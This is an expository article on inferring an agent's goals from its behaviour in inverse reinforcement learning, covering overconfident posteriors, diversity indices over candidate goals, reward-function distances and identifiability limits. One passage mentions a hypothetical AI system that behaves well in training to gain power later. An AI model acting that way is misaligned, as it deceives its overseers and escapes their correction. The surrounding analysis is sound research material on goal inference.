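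Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues measured how far off such approximations can be. They simulated experts in 100 random grid worlds and gave each method five short trajectories per world. For every state, each method produced a range that should contain the true reward with 90 percent probability. The ranges contained it 89 percent of the time for ValueWalk and 90 percent for QVIRL, the paper's new variational method, but only 52 percent for AVRIL, an older variational method. AVRIL uses a single best guess of the Q* values and ties the rewards to it, which leaves out the uncertainty about Q*. AVRIL just returns the prior if the analyst sets the tie too loosely, and its posterior shrinks toward a single point if the tie is too tight.

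Such false certainty can also keep an observer from collecting the data that would correct it. When the researchers used each method's uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request next, AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests, while QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk.

### When the true explanation is missing

The simulated experts in those tests followed the exponential rule. With a real system, the true explanation may not be among the candidates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in this case the posterior concentrates on a particular set of the wrong candidates as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions under which it concentrates around the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the process that produced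 the data. Under those conditions, the observer becomes certain of the closest available explanation even though it is wrong.

Suppose the robot turns left at the second junction 70 percent of the time, and the observer considers only A, which predicts 90 percent, and B, which predicts 10 percent. The KL divergence from the robot's actual behavior is 0.15 for A and 1.03 for B. After 70 left turns and 30 right turns, the odds in favor of A are 9⁴⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁸ to 1. But A predicted only 10 right turns, so these odds show only that B fits much worse than A, not that A fits well.

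A wrong assumption about how the system chooses can do more harm, because it can lead the observer to favor the wrong goal even when the right one is on the list. Suppose the robot wants D, which favors right at both junctions, but a steering fault makes it turn left 80 percent of the time. After 16 left turns and 4 right turns, the observer's odds for A against D are 9¹² to 1, or about 280 billion to 1, and further data would increase them.

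*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports a general result of this kind by Skalse and Abate, that the inferred reward function is almost always wrong if an analyst assumes the wrong rule for how an agent chooses. The exponential rule still identifies the best actions in the long run if the agent takes its best action more often than any other, but the faulty robot doesn't do that. Smaller errors do less damage. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an apprentice can do about as well as the expert it learns from if the expert behaves as though it had a slightly different reward.

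### Two equally wrong goals

Yang and Zhu (2018) show in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that when two wrong candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior usually moves away from 50–50. In their simplest case, someone tosses a fair coin, and the observer allows only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 0.4 or that it has a probability of 0.6. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior goes to nearly 1 on one of the two hypotheses, and chance determines which.

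The robot that split its trips evenly between A and B misled its observer in this way. A robot with no goal that turns at random at 100 junctions where A and B disagree can do the same. If the observer allows only A or B, with a reliability of 0.9, it ends up more than 99 percent sure of a goal the robot doesn't have in 76 percent of runs. The posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the robot takes the turn that A favors 49, 50 or 51 times, which has a probability of 0.24.

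Assuming a lower reliability delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the two goals ends above 99 percent. (With a reliability of 0.6, the robot case is the same as the coin case of Yang and Zhu.)

| Random turns observed | Assumed reliability 0.6 | Assumed reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 98% |

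More data make the problem worse, as Giordano (2025) shows in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, because the posterior depends on the difference between the numbers of left and right turns rather than on the share of left turns. As the number of turns n grows, the share gets closer to one half, but the difference tends to grow roughly as the square root of n. It is typically around 10 after 100 turns and around 100 after 10,000.

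Near ties cause similar trouble to exact ties. When Yang and Zhu changed the two hypotheses about the fair coin to 0.42 and 0.6, the first was closer to the truth and would eventually win. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a posterior above 0.99 in 14.8 percent of datasets, and this risk stayed above 1 percent until there were more than 11,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem arises only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions, so with 0.4 against 0.42, the better one wins without difficulty.

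Yang and Zhu studied why Bayesian methods in evolutionary biology often assign nearly 100 percent probability to one family tree of species, even when different analyses of the same data support conflicting trees. They simulated DNA sequences from a known tree and analyzed them with a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes. With sequences 10,000 sites long, the analysis assigned more than 99 percent probability to a wrong tree in 16.6 percent of cases. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar cases in economics and neuroscience, in which the posterior concentrated on one model although other measures of fit did not strongly favor any model, and a moderate change in the data could shift it to another.

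The observer can reduce the danger by treating the reliability as unknown. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, discusses a fair coin and an observer who believes only that it favors heads or tails by some unknown amount. For the robot, this corresponds to goal A or goal B with any reliability between 0.5 and 1. In the long run, the posterior on A is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 rather than settling at one half, so one of the two goals ends above 99 percent in only about 2 percent of runs. More usefully, the estimate of the reliability converges on 0.5, so the observer can tell that the robot is choosing at random and that neither goal explains its behavior.

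Another remedy is to add "the robot turns at random" to the list, as Yang and Zhu discuss for the coin. That solves this particular case, provided the observer thinks of it. Resampling the data is a check that requires no new hypothesis. The earlier record of 52 lefts and 48 rights put A far ahead. The observer draws 100 turns at random from that record, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recalculates the posterior. B comes out ahead in about 31 percent of the resampled records.

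## Numbers that summarize a distribution over goals

The robot's posterior has four entries, so an observer can simply read them. With hundreds of candidate goals she needs a summary. For goals A, B, C and D, with posteriors of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, the usual summaries are:

- **Largest share:** the posterior of the most probable goal, which is 0.81.
- **Lead:** the largest share divided by the next largest, 0.81 / 0.09 = 9.
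- **Entropy:** −Σ_g p(g) ln p(g) = 0.65 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when one goal has all the probability. Its maximum for four goals is ln 4, or 1.39, when all are equally likely.
- **Effective number of goals:** the exponential of the entropy, 1.92. The posterior is as spread out as one divided equally among slightly fewer than two goals.
- **Inverse Simpson index:** 1 / Σ_g p(g)² = 1.49. The sum of squares, 0.67, is the chance that two independent draws from the posterior give the same goal.

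The last two come from ecology, where they are computed from the shares of species in a community. In *Entropy and diversity* (2006), Lou Jost argues for converting entropies into effective numbers because entropy is not proportional to the number of alternatives. Doubling the number of equally common species from eight to sixteen raises the entropy, with logarithms to base 2, only from 3 to 4.

Both effective numbers belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

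D_q = (Σ_g p(g)^q)^(1/(1−q))

Improbable goals affect D_q less as the order q increases. For the robot, D₀ is 4, the number of goals with nonzero probability. D₁, defined as a limit, is 1.92, and D₂ is 1.49. As q grows without bound, D_q approaches 1/0.81, or 1.23. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematics book, economists have used the reciprocals of these numbers to measure concentration.

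The summaries can disagree about which of two posteriors is more concentrated:

| Posterior | Largest share | Lead | Entropy | Effective number | Inverse Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's | 0.81 | 9 | 0.65 | 1.92 | 1.49 |
| 0.81 and one rival at 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| 0.81 and nineteen rivals at 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 | 1.05 | 2.85 | 1.52 |
| 0.09 and ninety-one rivals at 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 | 4.41 | 82 | 58 |

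The largest share is the same in the first three rows because it doesn't depend on how the rivals divide the rest. The lead depends only on the top two goals, so the last posterior, whose best goal is probably wrong, has the same lead as the robot's. The lead and the effective number rank the second and third rows in opposite orders of concentration. The lead is useful for judging whether any single rival is a serious contender, and the effective number for judging how many possibilities remain open.

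None of the five numbers measures how well the leading goal predicts the behavior, since a coin-tossing robot would have produced the same values. The same formulas measure how single-minded the robot is when they are applied to mixture weights instead of a posterior. An even split between goals A and B then gives an effective number of 2.

### Shimi's four scores for a goal

Probabilities compete for a fixed total, so one goal can gain only if another loses. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, Shimi scores each goal separately instead. He supposes that the observer knows what the system would do in every one of a finite set of environments. A goal specifies, for each environment, the states to reach. He excludes any goal whose shortest description as a program is longer than the system's own, because otherwise "wherever the system ends up" would count as a goal and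 every system would achieve it perfectly. Each remaining goal has a "focus" with four parts:

- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal, rescaled. It helps to compare goals that score alike on the rest.
- **Generalization** is how often the system reaches the goal, averaged over environments and starting points from which that is possible, minus a correction for how easily random actions would get there.
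- **Efficiency** compares the number of steps the best possible policy would need with the number the system takes.
- **Explainability** is how closely the system's actions match those favored by a policy trained to pursue the goal. That policy need not be the best one, but it must do better than random by some factor.

Shimi's intuition is that the most representative goal depends mainly on generalization. He would choose a goal if it had a massive lead, "something like 2x the second largest generalization". If none does, the system has no clear representative goal. He leaves open what to conclude when two goals are both far ahead of the rest. He also says he doesn't know how to set the correction for random success or the factor by which the trained policy must beat chance.

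John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that these were not sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic contains everything in the data that bears on some question, and Shimi had not argued that these numbers captured everything relevant to a system's goal-directedness. Wentworth also thought the formulas were arbitrary, and used explainability as an example. Shimi defines the deviation at each step as the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen action, divided by the value of the best action. For the robot described earlier, a left turn toward the charger was worth 8.1 and a right turn about 6.6, so if it turns right, its deviation is 1.54 / 8.1, or 19 percent. Adding 100 to both values doesn't change what the robot should do, but it reduces the deviation to 1.4 percent, and the charger now seems to explain a turn away from it almost perfectly.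 Wentworth concluded that the scores were proxies, which would become unreliable once anyone optimized a system against them.

Shimi first replied that he had meant the claim loosely, as a way of making research questions concrete. After a private conversation, he agreed with Wentworth. He described the task as finding requirements that only one formula could satisfy, since there is no particular reason to choose a formula that is one of many solutions. Another reader asked whether a lower score was supposed to mean a safer system. Shimi answered that he wanted the whole pattern of scores across goals rather than a single number, though he thought a system with one goal that generalizes far better than any other was more at risk of the problems people associate with goal-directedness. In his later post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he called much of his earlier thinking confused.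 He still aimed to understand behavior, but gave more weight to what a system could have learned from its training.

The proposal for a twofold lead also struggles to separate goals that produce nearly the same behavior, a weakness readers had already found in its predecessor, Shimi's *Focus* (2020). *Focus* measured how close a system's policy comes to the policies that training on a goal would produce. Michele Campolo imagined a long row of states in which an agent can step forward or return to the start. One agent's goal is state 50 and another's is state 51. Their policies differ in a single state, so each agent scores almost perfectly on the other's goal. Shimi answered that perhaps behavior cannot distinguish the two. Under the newer score, neither goal can have twice the generalization of the other, because an agent on its way to state 51 passes through state 50.

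Joe Collman noted that a system that fetches bananas would also score perfectly on the goal "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". He suggested testing each goal across many environments, including one with no bananas where the system can checkmate in one move. The 2021 version defines goals across environments. But Shimi pointed out that a broader goal always scores at least as high as a narrower one it contains, so he relied on a penalty for goals that are too easy to achieve.

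### Splitting a goal in two

Near-copies of a goal cause the same problem for posteriors. Suppose goal A is to reach a certain room, and the observer replaces it with "reach the room by noon" and "reach the room by one o'clock". The robot always arrives by eleven, so both versions predict the same turns. If they share A's prior of 0.25 equally, each has a posterior of 0.405, and with ten such versions each would have 0.081.

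| | A whole | A in two versions | A in ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.09 (B and C) |
| Lead | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number | 1.92 | 3.36 | 12.4 |
| Inverse Simpson | 1.49 | 2.90 | 12.2 |
| All versions of A together | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The robot and the forecasts of its turns are unchanged, but the ninefold lead has disappeared. With ten versions, the most probable single entries are B and C, even though the evidence counts against them. An analyst could make almost any system look unfocused by describing its goal in enough detail, or make it look focused by describing the rival goals in detail and the favored goal in general terms.

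*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses this problem of granularity in a general argument against measuring goal-directedness. In one of its examples, a mouse heading for cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want to eat now or secure the cheese for later, or may really be trying to stave off hunger. In another, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Any goal with n conditions has more specific versions with n + 1 conditions, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of these goals a system is directed toward. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

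The table supports the objection for counts of goals and for leads, because those numbers depend on the list of goals as well as on the robot. The objection is weaker for predictions, since the chance that the robot turns left at its next visit to the first junction is 0.82 in every column. That chance would change only if the observer gave each version of A a full share of the prior, as in the earlier example with a fifth goal, E. With two versions, it would rise to 0.86. So an observer who adds detail to one goal should divide that goal's prior among the versions, which she can do without knowing which level of detail is right.

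### Grouping goals and discounting near-copies

The simplest fix is to add up the posteriors of equivalent goals before computing anything, which restores the 0.81 and the lead of 9. Which goals are equivalent depends on the situations under consideration. If only the first junction matters, A and B form one group with a posterior of 0.90, C and D form another with 0.10, and the effective number is 1.38. The observer can also keep both the groups and the versions within them, because the effective number of 3.36 is the effective number of groups (1.92) times a weighted average of the effective number of versions within each group (1.75).

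Near-copies are harder to group. If each of ten goals differs only slightly from the next, there may be no natural place to draw a line between them, although the first and the tenth are very different. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, avoid drawing lines. They observe that standard indices rate a community of six species of barnacle as highly as one of six dramatically different species. Their remedy is to give each pair of species i and j a similarity Z_ij, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They then replace each share p_i with

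(Zp)_i = Σ_j Z_ij p_j

The ordinariness of species i, written (Zp)_i, is the expected similarity between that species and an individual drawn at random. At order 1, the similarity-adjusted effective number is the exponential of −Σ_i p_i ln (Zp)_i. If all similarities between different species are 0, it equals the usual effective number.

If the two versions of A have a similarity of 0.9, each has an ordinariness of 0.405 + 0.9 × 0.405, or 0.77. The effective number is then 2.00, close to the 1.92 for the undivided goal. A similarity of 0.5 gives 2.42, and a similarity of 1 gives exactly 1.92. Leinster and Cobbold make the same point with an example of three species, in which taxonomists reclassify the most common species as two. An index that depends only on the most abundant species doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species are treated as completely different, but changes only slightly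 if their similarity is 0.9.

Adjusting for similarity can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies in the canopy and understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. When they treated all species as completely different, the canopy was at least as diverse at every order. When they counted species of the same genus as half similar, the understorey was more diverse at orders above about 1, because 72 percent of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus. The ranking of two AI systems could reverse in the same way if one had many variants of a single aim among its candidate goals and the other had a few unrelated aims.

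Researchers have begun to apply the index to the output of AI systems. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) uses it for the places that image generators depict. Counting similar items as partly the same can only lower the effective number, so the paper is wrong to state that ignoring similarity always gives a smaller number.

The effective number depends on how the analyst chooses the similarities between goals. Counting goals that agree at one of the two junctions as half similar lowers the robot's effective number from 1.92 to 1.26, without any splitting. Leinster and Cobbold answer that diversity does depend on which characteristics one cares about, so a community can be genetically varied and functionally uniform without contradiction. That is a fair answer for goals as well, but it leaves the analyst to decide which characteristics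 matter. If similarity were based on observed behavior, an AI system that seeks reward would be grouped with one that behaves well in training to gain power later. The effective number would then be close to 1 and would hide the most important difference between them.

### Distances between reward functions

An alternative is to compare the goals themselves, but subtracting one reward function from another, state by state, gives a misleading distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by 100 produces a function far from the original without changing any preference, while a function with tiny rewards is very close to its exact opposite.

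Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes such irrelevant differences:

1. Put both reward functions into a standard form that removes potential shaping. Shaping assigns each state a potential and adds to every move the discounted potential of the new state minus that of the old one. These additions never change which policies are best.
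2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen distribution of moves. Correlation is unaffected by scale.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Suppose a user values reaching three rooms at 2, 1 and 0, and an agent has learned the values 2, 0 and 1. As long as the first room is open, the agent goes there under either reward function. If it is closed, the agent goes to the third room, which the user likes least. With all moves weighted equally, the EPIC distance is 0.5, so it reflects a difference that can't be seen in the agent's behavior while the first room is open.

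Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much reward is lost by following the best policy for the wrong one. The limit holds even in an environment with different dynamics, provided the chosen distribution covers the moves that the policies make. They suggest using these distances to cluster reward functions learned by different methods, and expect larger clusters to be correct more often. An observer could cluster samples from a posterior in the same way and report the largest cluster's share instead of the best goal's.

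Skalse and colleagues criticize EPIC and propose a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that accounts for how the environment responds to actions. If an action leads at random to one of two rooms, only its average reward matters for choosing between policies, so STARC also treats two reward functions as equivalent when they divide the same average differently between the rooms. It then rescales the standardized functions to a common size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of loss. However, a STARC distance holds for only one environment, so two goals that are close in one building may be far apart in another.

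Leinster and Cobbold's formula requires similarities, and subtracting these distances from 1 makes unrelated goals look too similar. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly unrelated. It puts their STARC distance at about 0.5, but half the straight-line distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is 0.71, as with EPIC. At a distance of 0.71, subtracting from 1 makes unrelated goals 29 percent similar, so a hundred equally likely unrelated goals have an effective number of only 3.3. Using the correlation as the similarity, with negative values set to 0, gives the correct effective number of 100.

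### Rewards on a continuous scale

When rewards can take any value in a range, the posterior is a density, and its entropy, called differential entropy, is an integral instead of a sum. This integral depends on the units of reward. Suppose the observer knows only that the reward for reaching the charger lies between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The differential entropy is ln 1, or 0. If she expresses the same reward in tenths, so that it lies between 40 and 50, the differential entropy becomes ln 10, or 2.30. In larger units it would be negative. For a bell-shaped posterior over many rewards, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix depends on the units in the same way. Rewards have no natural unit, so a single value of differential entropy doesn't show how concentrated the posterior is, and two values are comparable only if both analyses used the same scale.

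The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior avoids this defect because it does not depend on the units of reward. If the prior allowed any reward between 0 and 10 and the observer has narrowed the range to 4–5, the divergence is ln 10. It is still ln 10 if reward is measured in tenths, where the range shrinks from 0–100 to 40–50.

Splitting a goal also leaves the divergence unchanged. For the robot, it is 0.74 nats whether A is left whole or split into two or ten versions, as long as the versions share A's prior, because splitting divides the prior and the posterior by the same factor. But the divergence measures how far the evidence has moved the observer, not how concentrated her posterior is. For the earlier observer who went from 0.9 on A to 0.991, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, although her posterior is the more concentrated of the two. Reporting the divergence next to the effective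 number would show how much of the concentration was already in the prior.

### Two meanings of entropy

In maximum entropy IRL, one of the most widely used forms of IRL, the entropy measures the randomness of behavior, not uncertainty about goals. The method selects the most random behavior that matches the demonstrations on certain averages, such as how often the expert crosses a puddle, so that it assumes nothing beyond those averages. Gleave and colleagues describe it as choosing "the highest entropy reward function" that fits the demonstrations, but the entropy is that of the behavior the reward function produces.

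After one trip, the posterior over goals and the robot's pair of turns under goal A happen to have the same entropy, 0.65 nats. If the robot turns left at both junctions again on a second trip, the entropy over goals falls to 0.13 nats, but the entropy of its behavior under goal A stays at 0.65. Conversely, a robot that never errs has a behavioral entropy of 0, but an observer who has seen it only at the first junction still cannot tell whether its goal is A or B. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts the maximum entropy framework to build MEG, a measure of how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy, so the "entropy" in MEG's name is also an entropy of behavior.

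## Goals that behavior cannot tell apart

The robot's second turn broke the tie between A and B, but no amount of watching can break a tie between equivalent goals.

A reward of zero everywhere is the simplest example of a goal that behavior can never rule out. Every policy earns the same total under it, so every policy is optimal and the reward fits any behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats such degeneracy as a key difficulty of IRL. Many other reward functions also make an observed policy optimal, so the paper proposes choosing the one under which that policy beats its alternatives by the most. This gives a usable answer, but the choice is a convention that nothing in the behavior supports.

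If agents choose by the exponential rule, a few more trips like that would rule out the zero reward. An agent with zero reward would pick its actions at random, so it would go left twice with probability 0.25, compared with 0.81 under goal A. But the exponential rule cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

### Different rewards, same behavior

Shaping, which EPIC strips out before comparing two reward functions, adds

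γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s and γ is the discount factor. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. (If the path ends, its final state must have a potential of 0, and if it goes on forever, discounting shrinks the last term to 0.) The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount.

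Suppose a robot can be in a hall, in a corridor or at its charger. From the hall it can wait or go to the corridor, and from the corridor it can go back or enter the charger, where the trip ends. It earns 10 for entering the charger and nothing for other moves. The discount factor is 0.9, and this time the reward for the first move is not discounted. The corridor has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

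| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q* | Shaped Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: wait | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Hall: go to corridor | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Corridor: go back | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Corridor: enter charger | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The original and shaped rewards lead to the same behavior, even though someone who read only the shaped rewards would conclude that the robot's goal is to enter the corridor and avoid going back, and that charging is irrelevant. In each state, the best action is the same under both sets of rewards. The margin by which it is best is also the same, 0.9 in the hall and 1.9 in the corridor, because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q* of every action in s. The exponential rule depends only on these margins, so with α = 1 the robot leaves the hall for the corridor 71 percent of the time under either set. The robot can't gain by collecting the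 reward of 9 repeatedly, because going back gives −10, which one step of discounting turns into −9. In effect, shaping moves the reward for charging one step earlier, so entering the corridor stands in for charging as the goal.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping always preserves the best policies. It also proved that if nothing is known about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

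### What unlimited behavior reveals

An observer usually does know something about the environment, and then more reward functions fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described all of them for an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Such an agent follows a close relative of the exponential rule. Let v(s) be the total the agent expects from state s onward, and let λ set the size of the bonus. Then the reward for taking action a in state s is

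f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

An observer who watches long enough can learn the policy π and the transition probabilities P, but nothing about v. Cao and colleagues proved that for every choice of v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The policy fixes n × (k − 1) of them, which leaves n free, one per state. Economists knew a version of this result earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who studied how people make sequences of choices.

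Setting v to 0 everywhere gives a member of the set in which the reward for each action is λ times the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward as a convenient representative of the set. It is a strange goal, because it describes an agent that ignores the future and likes each action as much as it is inclined to take it. Every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability fits a goal of this kind.

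In the formula, behavior depends on both the immediate reward for an action and the value of where it leads, and observing a second agent that weighs the future differently can separate the two. Cao and colleagues proved that the behavior of two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. For example, a second robot with a discount factor of 0.5, and α = 1 as before, would leave the hall 92 percent of the time under the original rewards and 99 percent of the time under those in the shaped column. Changing the environment helps less reliably. It works in their theorem because rewards there depend only on the state and the action. If rewards can also depend on the next state, shaping that uses the agent's own discount factor cannot be detected from behavior in any environment, as Ng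 and colleagues showed.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to several kinds of data, including a person's choices of the better of two stretches of behavior. For each kind, they asked which changes to a reward function would leave even an infinite dataset the same.

| Unlimited data | Changes the data cannot reveal |
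|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Choices under the exponential rule, with α known | Shaping, and dividing an action's average reward differently among its random outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from the start | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible moves |
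| Error-free comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible moves, the scale of all rewards and, in some environments, more |

Noisy comparisons between two stretches of behavior reveal more than error-free ones. If a person errs more often on close calls, the error rate shows how much better one stretch is than the other, whereas error-free judgments show only which is better. This requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues caution that errors in real data rarely do.

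Unvisited states further widen the range of rewards that fit the behavior. If an agent never enters part of a building, the rewards there can take any value under the exponential rule, according to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). If the observer instead assumes the agent always acts optimally, the only constraint on those rewards is that they must not make a detour into that part worthwhile.

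### When a tie matters

Many of these ties are harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, a tie matters for a given use only if the tied reward functions lead to different results in that use. Any source in the table except error-free comparisons is enough to find the best policy for the environment that produced the data. Error-free comparisons can leave the sizes of rewards undetermined, and an agent needs those sizes to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

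Reward functions that fit the same behavior in one environment can imply different values in another. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors at random, and the observer has worked out that a ride is worth 5 on average. Each floor may be worth 5, or the first may be worth 100 and the second −90. The robot behaves identically in the two cases as long as the lift is random. If engineers rebuild the lift so that it always stops at the second floor, a ride is worth either 5 or −90. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when rewards depend on where an action leads, this can happen wherever the effects of actions have changed. For any choice of values, some reward function fits all the old behavior and yields those values in the new environment.

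*IR³* (2026) derives a similar limit for language models. Its method compares a trained model's answers with those of a baseline model, and it can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. An observer can learn which of two answers to the same question the model favors and by how much, but not whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another. That is enough to predict answers, but it would not show whether a model that could steer the conversation would prefer some topics. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, derives the same limit for systems whose behavior changes exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

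Some researchers therefore no longer try to recover the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward that preserves how a player responds to an opponent, but even this can be impossible to find if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of strategies.

### A rational agent and its mirror image

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They had people in mind, whose choices depart from rationality in systematic ways. Their argument runs as follows:

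1. Behavior is the output of a planner applied to a reward function. The planner p contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes, so that p(R) = π.
2. An observer who knew what the agent would do in every situation would still know only π.
3. For any reward function R, some planner produces π from it, namely one that ignores R and always returns π. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function.
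4. The observer might prefer simple explanations, and measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.
5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does. Any program for a fitting pair already contains π, and a few extra lines turn π into one of these.
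6. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair in which both are reversed, with a planner that does for R what p would do for −R. Reversing takes only a few more lines, so the two pairs are about equally complex.
7. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The first three steps are close to trivial. Steps 5 and 6 hold for any programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann offer step 7 as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human planning would need thousands of such details. It would also need many judgments about what counts as a mistake, and cultures differ and individuals change their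 minds about these. The conjecture is plausible, but the most troubling result doesn't depend on it, because step 6 is enough to make the right reward function tie with its exact opposite.

The two can still differ in probability after step 6. A typical simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of ten bits, which is tiny for a program describing a person, makes one about a thousand times as probable as the other. Step 6 does mean that no behavior will ever change that ratio.

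In the two-junction example, goals A and D favor opposite turns at both junctions. A perverse robot with goal D, which takes the wrong turn 90 percent of the time, therefore behaves exactly like a normal robot with goal A, which takes the correct turn 90 percent of the time. If the observer puts a prior of 0.5 on each kind of planner, then after two left turns the posterior is 0.41 on A, 0.41 on D and 0.09 on each of the other goals. A is now tied with D, whereas earlier it was the leading goal, nine times as probable as B. If she instead puts 0.99 on the normal planner, the posterior on A is 0.80 and rises as the robot keeps turning left, but it can't exceed 0.99, her prior that the robot is normal.

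### Assumptions that break the tie

Most people would dismiss the perverse robot at once, because nobody sets out to build a machine that reliably fails. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowing how robots are made, not from watching one turn left. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind normative assumptions, and infer that people must share many of them because people often agree about what others want. Not all such cases are far-fetched, since the robot with the steering fault also wanted D and usually turned left.

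These assumptions are still needed when complexity measures are added. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the absurd pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes their three examples, but it allows other absurd pairs that use one trick in half the situations and another in the rest.

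In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested which assumptions are enough in practice to infer an agent's rewards. They simulated twelve kinds of agent on small grids, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, and trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning while inferring their rewards. Assuming that an agent plans in the same way across many tasks was not enough, because an agent that minimizes the reversed reward also plans in the same way across tasks. So they also either assumed that the agent is close to optimal or used a set of tasks whose rewards they already knew.

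They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward one would earn by acting on the rewards it inferred:

| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the exponential rule | 80% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner with no such help | 3% |

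The last method inferred worthless rewards but predicted behavior well. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. An analyst who judged the methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen this one, even though it had learned nothing about the agent's goal.

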